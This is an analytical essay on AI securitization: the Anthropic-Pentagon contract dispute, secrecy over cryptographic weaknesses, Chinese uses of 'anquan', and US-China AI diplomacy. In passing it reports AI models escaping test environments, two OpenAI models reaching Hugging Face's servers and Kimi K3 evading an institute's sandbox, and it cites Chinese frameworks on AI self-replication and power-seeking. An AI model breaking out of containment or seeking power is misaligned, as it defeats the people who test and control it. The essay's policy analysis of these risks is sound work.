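In early 2026, a public dispute arose over whether a company could set its own limits on the Pentagon's use of its AI models. Anthropic had held a defence contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and its Claude models ran on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

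Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Officials threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to label it a supply-chain risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that Anthropic endangered it.

When the deadline passed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them six months to switch. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, and the Pentagon formalized it in early March. Congress had created such powers mainly to keep saboteurs and foreign adversaries out of government systems. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of the deadline.

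Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures after finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the label was lawful.

The Pentagon made a serious argument that elected officials and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a commander can't depend on a supplier who might object during an operation. Officials also said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human control. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to choose targets alone, and that the law did not yet account for what AI can do with data the government may lawfully buy. The Pentagon could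 have ended the contract and used another supplier. The label went further because it also affected every contractor that used Anthropic's technology on military work.

The dispute fits neither school perfectly. Trump and Hegseth made loud public accusations, as the Copenhagen School would expect, but the practical effect came from a procurement category that contractors had to apply. The dispute also affected outside scrutiny, because Anthropic's two limits were among the few public facts about how the armed forces might use a frontier model. If contracts permit any lawful use on classified networks, citizens have to trust officials' reading of the law, and a supplier that disagrees has a strong reason to keep quiet.

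### Weaknesses in cryptography

In other cases, companies have restricted information themselves. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company had made its discovery separately and told the American government before announcing it. They withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but brought forward their own switch to newer standards to the first half of 2027.

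Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the Americans had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

The argument for withholding the methods is strong. Security researchers normally report a software flaw privately to its maker and publish once users have had time to install a fix. But an algorithm built into millions of products has no single maker and can take years to replace, so publishing an attack on it early would help criminals and hostile governments before most people could protect themselves.

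Secrecy means that almost nobody can judge the danger or whether the response is adequate. A bank cannot tell which of its systems to replace first, and independent mathematicians cannot check whether the attack is close to becoming practical. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the announcement, although *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) reported that a standard used in online finance had survived. It also matters who is told first. The National Security Agency protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it could have reasons both to repair a weakness and to exploit it.

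In the 1970s, IBM designed a cipher that became the American government's Data Encryption Standard, and the National Security Agency helped shape the final version. IBM's engineers had discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and strengthened the cipher against it. They kept the method secret at the agency's request. Outsiders could not learn the reasons for the design and suspected a hidden weakness for years. They also had reason for doubt because the agency had pushed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possibility. Around 1990, two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the method, and their work showed that the design resisted it. Until then, users could not have known that the secrecy had protected them.

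### Evidence that only the inspector may read

The public received the conclusion of METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but not most of the strongest evidence. Anthropic redacted that evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

That reason is plausible, because evidence about how AI accelerates research may include the techniques that make it work, and publishing them could hasten the development that worries METR. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors. Readers can't tell how much of the missing text was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable, and Anthropic, which made the redactions, had an interest in calling it dangerous.

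The review was useful despite the redactions. METR could disclose that evidence was missing, and it could publish the unwelcome finding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Few people outside the company could have reached that finding. But other researchers cannot repeat the analysis, and METR needs Anthropic's consent to see the data again. A second reviewer with the same access, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could check whether the redactions were justified without publishing anything that would help a rival. Setting a date for releasing the evidence would also help, because details of a research method that give a developer an advantage in 2026 may be common knowledge a few years later.

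## Safety and security in Chinese AI policy

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so the name of Britain's AI Safety Institute could stay the same in Chinese when it became the AI Security Institute. Chinese officials use the word for faulty software, foreign spying, and machines that escape human control. Foreign readers may therefore disagree about whether an official sentence calls for better engineering or tighter political control, and it may call for both.

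### Hard hats and spies

The Chinese word anquan means both safety and security. It appears in the terms for hard hats and seat belts, and in the name of the Ministry of State Security, one of the country's intelligence agencies. Vuori traces the word to Japan, where scholars of the Meiji period combined two old characters to translate European ideas of safety and security. Chinese writers borrowed it around 1915 to describe things like miners' lamps. Nationalist politicians began applying it to the survival of the nation only in the 1930s.

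The Communists were even slower to adopt the term *anquan*. Mao Zedong's collected words run to more than 20 million characters but include fewer than 70 formal uses of it. Mao called a mortal threat "counter-revolution", and many people died after being given that label. In 1997 legislators rewrote the counter-revolutionary offences in the penal code as crimes of "jeopardizing national security" (*guojia anquan*) and kept death as the maximum penalty.

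Xi Jinping widened China's concept of national security in 2014 with the doctrine of comprehensive national security, which some translators call "holistic". He listed eleven fields: politics, territory, the military, the economy, culture, society, science and technology, information, ecology, nuclear matters and natural resources. Politics comes first, which Vuori reads as putting the supremacy of the Communist Party above everything else. Official lists have since grown and now include AI, but officials could already have placed almost any AI problem under one of the original fields. For example, a stolen model would fall under science and technology, and a chatbot that contradicts the party's version of history would fall under politics or culture.

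The Chinese word anquan can mean either safety or security, so researchers who study securitization in China can't treat the word alone as evidence of a securitizing move. Its meaning depends on the words around it. "National anquan" means national security and gives officials access to exceptional powers, while an "anquan hat" is a safety helmet. In texts about AI, the surrounding words often fit both meanings.

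### One sentence, two translations

In July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with four questions for humanity. The second, in the Chinese text of his *Keynote Speech at the Opening of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), is 当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？ The literal translation is "When algorithms take part in decisions, how is *anquan* to be guaranteed?"

Suppose an algorithm decides which districts lose electricity when the grid runs short. If anquan means safety, the concern is that the algorithm might cut off a hospital by mistake. Engineers would address this by testing the system, publishing its error rate and giving staff a way to overrule it. This would protect patients, and other grid operators, including foreign ones, would benefit from reading about the failures.

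If *anquan* means security, officials would ask who could make the algorithm controlling a power grid cut off a hospital. They would vet staff, choose domestic suppliers and restrict access to the code to protect the state's control over its infrastructure. They would want to hide failures because a published weakness helps an attacker. Under China's comprehensive national security doctrine, they might also ask whether a blackout would cause protests.

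The official English version from the news agency Xinhua, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), uses "How to ensure security". Xinhua's translators were inconsistent, writing "secure and controllable" in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. They also changed the emphasis of a sentence about China's own policy. In Chinese, Xi claimed that China had always given equal weight to development and anquan. In the English version, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", so a diplomat who read only that version would miss that Xi had given development equal weight.

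Xi asked for stronger anquan measures to keep AI under human control, but in the same paragraph he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about trade restrictions justified on anquan grounds, such as American chip controls.

### Security as a way to mobilize

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng (2021) argues that the central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Leaders in Beijing set a direction, but provinces and firms with their own budgets and interests do much of the work. A warning that the nation's future depends on AI gives a provincial governor a reason to spend money on it before a rival province does.

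According to Zeng, two old anxieties make the warning believable. One is the fear of falling behind in technology, which many Chinese people associate with defeats by better-armed foreign powers in the nineteenth century. The other is the party's concern about staying in power. Rivalry with the United States has strengthened both.

The audience Zeng describes is unusual for securitization theory. Tony Blair needed Parliament's consent to go to war in Iraq, whereas Chinese leaders outrank the officials they address and need their effort more than their consent. Exceptional measures are also hard to identify, since subsidies and industrial plans are normal politics in China. On a strict reading of the theory, Zeng has described a securitizing move that produced a great deal of activity but few clear exceptions to the rules. Much the same is true of the American action plan of 2025.

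Zeng also argues that Beijing's approach could be self-defeating, because an inward-looking, nationalist policy may damage the AI industry and China's ambition to lead it. Foreign customers have a reason to buy elsewhere if they hear that Chinese AI serves China's national security. Later events partly support this argument. American officials cited China's military-civil fusion to justify their chip controls, which is the kind of harm Zeng had in mind. But the best Chinese models are still only months behind the American ones, so the damage has not been crippling.

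### ChatGPT and the security dilemma

*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the success of OpenAI's chatbot made Chinese leaders worry about losing ground to the United States and about ideological and regime security. A chatbot is harder to censor than a web page because it composes a new answer each time, and an American chatbot has learned from text that Chinese censors never approved.

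Beijing tried to address both worries in its 2023 rules on generative AI. The rules required companies offering the technology to the public to uphold "core socialist values", but exempted systems not open to the public so that laboratories could keep experimenting. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders judged the country's technology and economy.

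Zeng describes the result as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel secure make another feel less secure, and the second state's response alarms the first. ChatGPT alarmed Beijing, China regulated the technology and built its own, and DeepSeek's success then alarmed Washington.

The sequence is convincing, but companies caused the alarm in both cases by releasing ChatGPT and DeepSeek's model, and neither government could easily promise the other that its companies would stop releasing such models. China's fear for its regime is also harder to relieve than its fear of falling behind. Washington could offer to sell China more chips, but it could hardly promise that American chatbots would not mention the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

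### The words around "safety"

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang (2026) tried to measure what different governments mean by safety. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the European Union's AI Act, Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Their software treated set phrases such as "high risk" as single terms and split the Chinese texts into words with the help of a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms. It then recorded which words appeared together within a moving window of 15 words.

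They scored each pair of words with a standard measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

score = ln [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) ] ÷ [ −ln p(x, y) ]

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means the words appear together no more often than chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. The table gives the word with the highest score for "safety", or for anquan in the Chinese texts.

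| Texts | Nearest neighbour | Score | Windows with the neighbour | Of these, windows that also have "safety" or anquan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 (73%) |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| China | stability (*wending*) | 0.242 | 135 | 128 (95%) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. In their account, Europeans certify a product that must not harm health or rights, Americans improve a system that must not fail, and Chinese officials supervise a service that must not disturb society. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments can't fix it, because the governments have no shared object to agree on.

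The American data are much too sparse to support the conclusion that Americans think of safety as engineering. The window moves forward one word at a time, so each word falls into 15 successive windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15, so it almost certainly occurs only once in the whole American collection, as does "reliability", the second-ranked word. A single sentence in one document could have produced the result.

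Guo and Zhang do not report the size of their collections, but their scores and counts imply about 2,000 windows for the United States, 6,200 for China and 7,400 for the European Union. Biden's order alone is many times longer than 2,000 words, so the software must have used only part of the text. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so some of the American material describes a policy that ended during the period studied.

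The scores also can't be compared across the three rows. Anquan appears in about 37 per cent of the Chinese windows, and a word that common can't score highly with any other word, because the two will often appear together by chance. The Chinese term for "rights and interests" never appears without anquan nearby, yet the pair scores only 0.225. The score of 0.242 for "stability" is close to the highest it could have reached. The table therefore doesn't show that Europeans link safety to health twice as strongly as Chinese officials link anquan to stability.

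The finding that China merges safety and security partly reflects the Chinese language, which uses one word, anquan, for both. The two therefore can't be neighbours in the Chinese texts, while in the European texts "security" is the second-closest neighbour of "safety". A fairer test would merge "safety" and "security" in the English texts, or have readers sort the Chinese uses of anquan by sense before counting. The mix of documents may also have shaped the result. "Content" and "labelling" rank among the most influential terms in the Chinese network, as one would expect if the collection includes rules on labelling AI-generated material. American rules on deepfakes might produce a similar pattern.

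The European and Chinese results are more reliable, though "stability" seems to occur only about nine times. They suggest that European rules tend to mention safety together with health, while Chinese rules tend to mention anquan together with social order. This is a difference of emphasis, and doesn't mean the governments disagree about what safety is. All three governments have described at least one danger in common, the loss of human control over AI. Biden's order covered models that might evade human control, companies that sign the European code must examine the risk, and Chinese regulators have written about it since 2024.

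Guo and Zhang are more persuasive about procedures. A European certificate and a Chinese registration cover different things, and neither provides the information the other side's regulator needs.

### Loss of control in leaders' texts and ministry documents

Xi's statements on loss of control have been brief and consistent. China published the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It called for AI to always remain under human control but did not explain how AI might escape that control. Xi repeated the demand in Shanghai in July 2026 and added that measures to prevent loss of control needed timely improvement. He did not mention extinction on either occasion.

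In September 2024, experts working under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a framework on AI anquan. They wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with people for control. A second version, published a year later, added that such behaviour could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival.

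These are risk claims in Corry's sense, because the drafters recommended precautions without naming an enemy. In May 2026 regulators turned some of these precautions into guidelines for AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

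In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI anquan. Chen was using the language of national securitization. He and the cyberspace regulator were using the same word for different dangers, which call for nearly opposite policies towards the United States.

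### What Chinese scholars add

Chinese researchers, including some close to the government, have been more explicit about AI risk than the government itself. In May 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and professors Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua University, joined Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in warning of an irreversible loss of human control over AI (*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, 2024). Leading Chinese experts have also created the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) presents this as a pivotal step in the country's approach to frontier AI.

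Yi Zeng, who warned the UN Security Council about human extinction in 2023, later explained superintelligence to a party newspaper's commentator in an interview titled *Why Is the World Watching Superintelligence?* (Peng and Zeng). He named failed alignment and loss of control as the core risks, and said a small error in a system's goals could become catastrophic as its abilities grew. Yao and Zhang (2024) of Fudan University discussed human extinction as a possible outcome in *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, but thought most of today's problems came from systems pursuing slightly wrong goals.

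Su and Jia (2025), in *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap*, dispute comparisons common in the West. They argue that likening AI to nuclear weapons hides how differently the two technologies work, and that Cold War thinking leaves out every country except the United States and China.

Some writers fit AI risk into Xi's doctrines. In *China's Plan for Global AI Security Governance*, Liu and Xu (2025) interpret AI anquan through Xi's Global Security Initiative, a foreign-policy programme built on "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security. Zhang Xin's opinion article *How to Keep the Initiative in AI Governance* lists technical loss of control among several risks that might threaten national security and the international order. In the next sentence, Zhang accuses some Western countries of using AI to hold others back.

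### A sentence in the party's journal

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay signed Qing Yuan (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a burst of intelligence in a looser sense, so some Chinese readers may not have recognised the technical idea of AI rapidly improving itself.

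Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the *Qiushi* essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (Thibodeau, 2026) reports his judgement but adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. An essay in *Qiushi* carries more weight than a professor's article because the party controls what the journal publishes, but it does not bind any ministry.

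The warning is also one sentence in a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan did not propose slowing AI development. The essay recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, which would postpone cooperation on the danger it calls the most alarming. It also criticises certain countries for *fan anquanhua*, roughly "over-securitization", meaning imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs in the name of security.

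Eleven days later the journal's website ran an extract, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). The editors kept the sentence on human survival word for word, but the extract did not include the complaint about over-securitization, which comes later in the essay. The editors clearly did not regret the sentence, though this doesn't prove that leaders had approved a new line.

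New laws would be better evidence of a change in policy. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. On 3 November the state's economic planning agency said China would accelerate that legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Neither announcement settles whether a future law will deal with loss of control separately from harmful content.

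### Shared danger or political control

On a hopeful reading, the ambiguity of anquan, which means both "safety" and "security", makes it easier for China to join talks about dangers to everyone. Officials can use the same word to discuss safety at a foreign meeting and to report on security to their superiors. They also don't have to persuade the party that control matters, because the party has never tolerated a rival centre of power and so has its own reasons to fear a machine that ignores instructions.

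On a more pessimistic reading, the word anquan allows the party to treat the shared danger as a matter for its existing system of control. The regulator that guided the two frameworks also censors the internet, and it already has tools for checking content and registering services. It could respond to a demand for more anquan by using those tools more widely. But a model could give approved answers to every political question and still deceive the people testing it. If a foreign government signed a joint statement on AI anquan, Beijing might later cite the statement to defend censorship.

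Chinese commentators can also use the danger to blame the United States. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a hacking test, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026) accepted that loss of control was a real risk but presented the incident as proof that America's market-led approach neglects anquan. Chinese companies also have trouble containing their models. The following month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

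Chinese ministry documents support the view that regulators are concerned about AI safety itself more than many critics of China would expect. The opposing view, that safety rules serve censorship and political control, does not easily explain why regulators wrote about self-replicating AI. Chinese law already allowed censorship, so they did not need that scenario to justify it. Letting users overrule an AI agent also does little for political control, and requiring developers to be able to stop one is a sensible precaution under any government.

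Still, those documents describe what developers should do, and outsiders have little evidence of how officials test for loss of control or what they have found. Foreign negotiators could reduce misunderstanding by relying less on the word anquan. The 2024 framework describes systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power. It also mentions self-awareness, which nobody knows how to measure, but engineers can test for the other behaviours, and an agreement could list them much more clearly in Chinese and English.

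## How the United States and China came to name a shared danger

American and Chinese officials first met formally to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should make sure AI always stays under human control, and Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". The governments have put very little of this in writing, and newspapers have reported several agreements based on only one side's account.

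| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | In one government's account | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | The talks took place | US: concern about Chinese misuse of AI. China: objections to American restrictions | Whether to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | | How either side would show that it complies |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | China: the governments will hold talks on AI | Subjects and dates |
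| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | US: both sides will say "super intelligence" | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | US: joint guardrails, and humans in military decisions. China: Xi's call for coordination on safety risks | What the guardrails are |

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's. The delegations issued no joint statement, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

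The choice of officials suggests that the two sides wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw them mainly as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted to manage specific risks from AI.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but it is narrow and has no means of verification. It also doesn't define control, so it is unclear whether a president with three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would have it. Still, the commitment addresses a danger both countries face from handing a decision to a machine. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before talks resumed in 2026,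 called the commitment the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump replaced Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

### An agreement announced in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not confirmed the agreement, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, though Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails.

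The rivalry continued despite the visit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. When Reuters reported in July that the two governments were planning AI talks, Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026).

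### Company staff and executives ask for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The March 2023 letter had demanded an immediate pause, but these employees asked for the means to slow down, which do not yet exist in a form that two rival countries could both trust.

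In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In the same appeal, Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

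Both governments at first treated the appeal as a trick to help the other side. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed fears of an existential threat as a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China the advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give it to the United States.

On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi held talks in Washington, Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's compliance, and finally a worldwide alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Altman also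 said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which weakens the usual claim that no company can leave the race.

### Washington: one dialogue with two names

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, had met in New York a few days before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussions as part of trade consultations. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

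Trump gave no public sign of wanting limits on AI. On the morning of the summit he wrote, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Later that day, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

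Both governments said they would hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, with the next exchange in November, and open a channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's text, published a day later, did not use the term.

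According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump prefers the new name because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". He therefore uses the name to praise the technology, not to warn about it. He also applies it to every AI system, while researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that far exceeds people. In the White House's vocabulary, an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary chatbot, and a promise never to build superintelligence, read literally, would rule out all AI.

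Neither government has said what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is equally unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If the two OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July 2026 had entered a Chinese electricity company's servers instead of Hugging Face's, Chinese officials might have suspected an American attack. A quick call from Washington could have calmed them, but it would also have revealed that an American laboratory had lost control of its models.

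The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs.

Each government then explained how far the dialogue should go. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Beijing, Guo said China wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI. He also called the dialogue integral to a relationship of "strategic stability" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). This fits the older reading that Beijing values the talks partly for their effect on the wider relationship.

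### Shenzhen: an understanding nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, three days after the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account presents this as Xi's view and does not list it among the points the leaders agreed on.

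Trump told the summit that he opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Yet he also said, without giving details, that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he meant guardrails agreed only between the United States and China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into what the word meant.

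Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, in a television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, but in the same interview he limited this to "major military actions".

Some warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would react too slowly. A rule covering "any" military decision would forbid this, but one covering only "major" operations would allow it, along with small drones that choose their own targets.

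Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, and the Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since leaders sometimes agree on a principle and write the text later. But until China confirms it, the understanding is weaker than the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, which both governments published.

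### Blocking powers, limits and a charge of capture

Amodei turned his call for a slowdown into a plan for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. Developers of the most capable models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The plan would let the government block a dangerous training run. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

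On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Under their proposal, a laboratory could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

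They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next pieces of text, so lower is better. A single number could appeal to governments that need something to verify. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity also depends on the test text and how a model divides it up, so American and Chinese laboratories would first have to agree on both.

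David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that large companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competitors. Rich companies can more easily afford outside tests and resident evaluators, and Roytburg makes a similar point about the safety rules that Amodei and Altman promoted at the UN.

Sacks's charge fits the waiting period much less well. A company that is ahead in using AI to build better AI has the most to lose from a compulsory delay, because its rivals can use the time to catch up. A company also doesn't obviously gain from a government power to stop its training runs. Sacks's argument is a good reason to exempt small developers from the costlier duties, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

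### Who asked for what, and who agreed

The executives' appeals in 2026 are closer to a complete securitizing move than their one-sentence statement of 2023. The executives named humanity as the thing in danger, although Amodei also wanted to protect the American lead. They asked for the state to have the power to halt research that is now legal. But the appeals lacked acceptance, since Trump's advisers rejected the central demands and Beijing never endorsed them.

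Trump and Xi had far more authority as speakers than the executives, but they asked for much less. The texts that both governments published in September name no referent object, mention the risks alongside benefits, and call only for talks and an open channel. Each side accepted this because it had to give up almost nothing. This is a thin form of riskification, since neither government took on a duty to report anything.

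The understanding on military decisions would go further, because each state would give up a possible use of its own forces. It would be the first restraint on AI to bind both countries since Lima. So far, the only evidence for it is an interview with one American official.

### Sears's conditions in 2026

Nathan Sears argued that great powers act on a danger to humanity when the distribution of power is stable, the people warning about the danger have influence at home, and leaders believe the danger is real.

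The balance of power between the United States and China in AI is not stable. The best Chinese models are only months behind, and METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that a small lead could grow quickly. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, while Amodei feared that Chinese companies might overtake American ones. When officials can't agree on who is winning, or how fast that could change, any limit looks like it might help the other side. Sears would have predicted the accusations that the two governments made in September.

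The people giving the warning have better access to political leaders than the atomic physicists had in 1946. Altman and Musk attended the state dinner for Xi, and their laboratories have knowledge that both governments want. But Sacks and Kratsios have access too, and the head of a company building the technology may be a less trusted witness than a physicist who had left the bomb project. Outsiders can read what Chinese scientists publish but have little idea who persuades Xi.

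Leaders' beliefs are the hardest condition to judge. Xi has called for human control of AI since 2023, which could reflect fear of what AI might do or just the party's dislike of anything it does not control. Trump went from "sick conspiracy" to "joint guardrails" in about two months. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been suiting his words first to a campaign against regulation and then to a friendly summit.

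On balance the conditions still favour the national frame, so Sears's theory would predict that the leaders would talk about a common danger but adopt no extraordinary measure against it, as has happened. This supports the theory only weakly, because the much simpler view that rivals avoid promises requiring sacrifice predicts the same thing.

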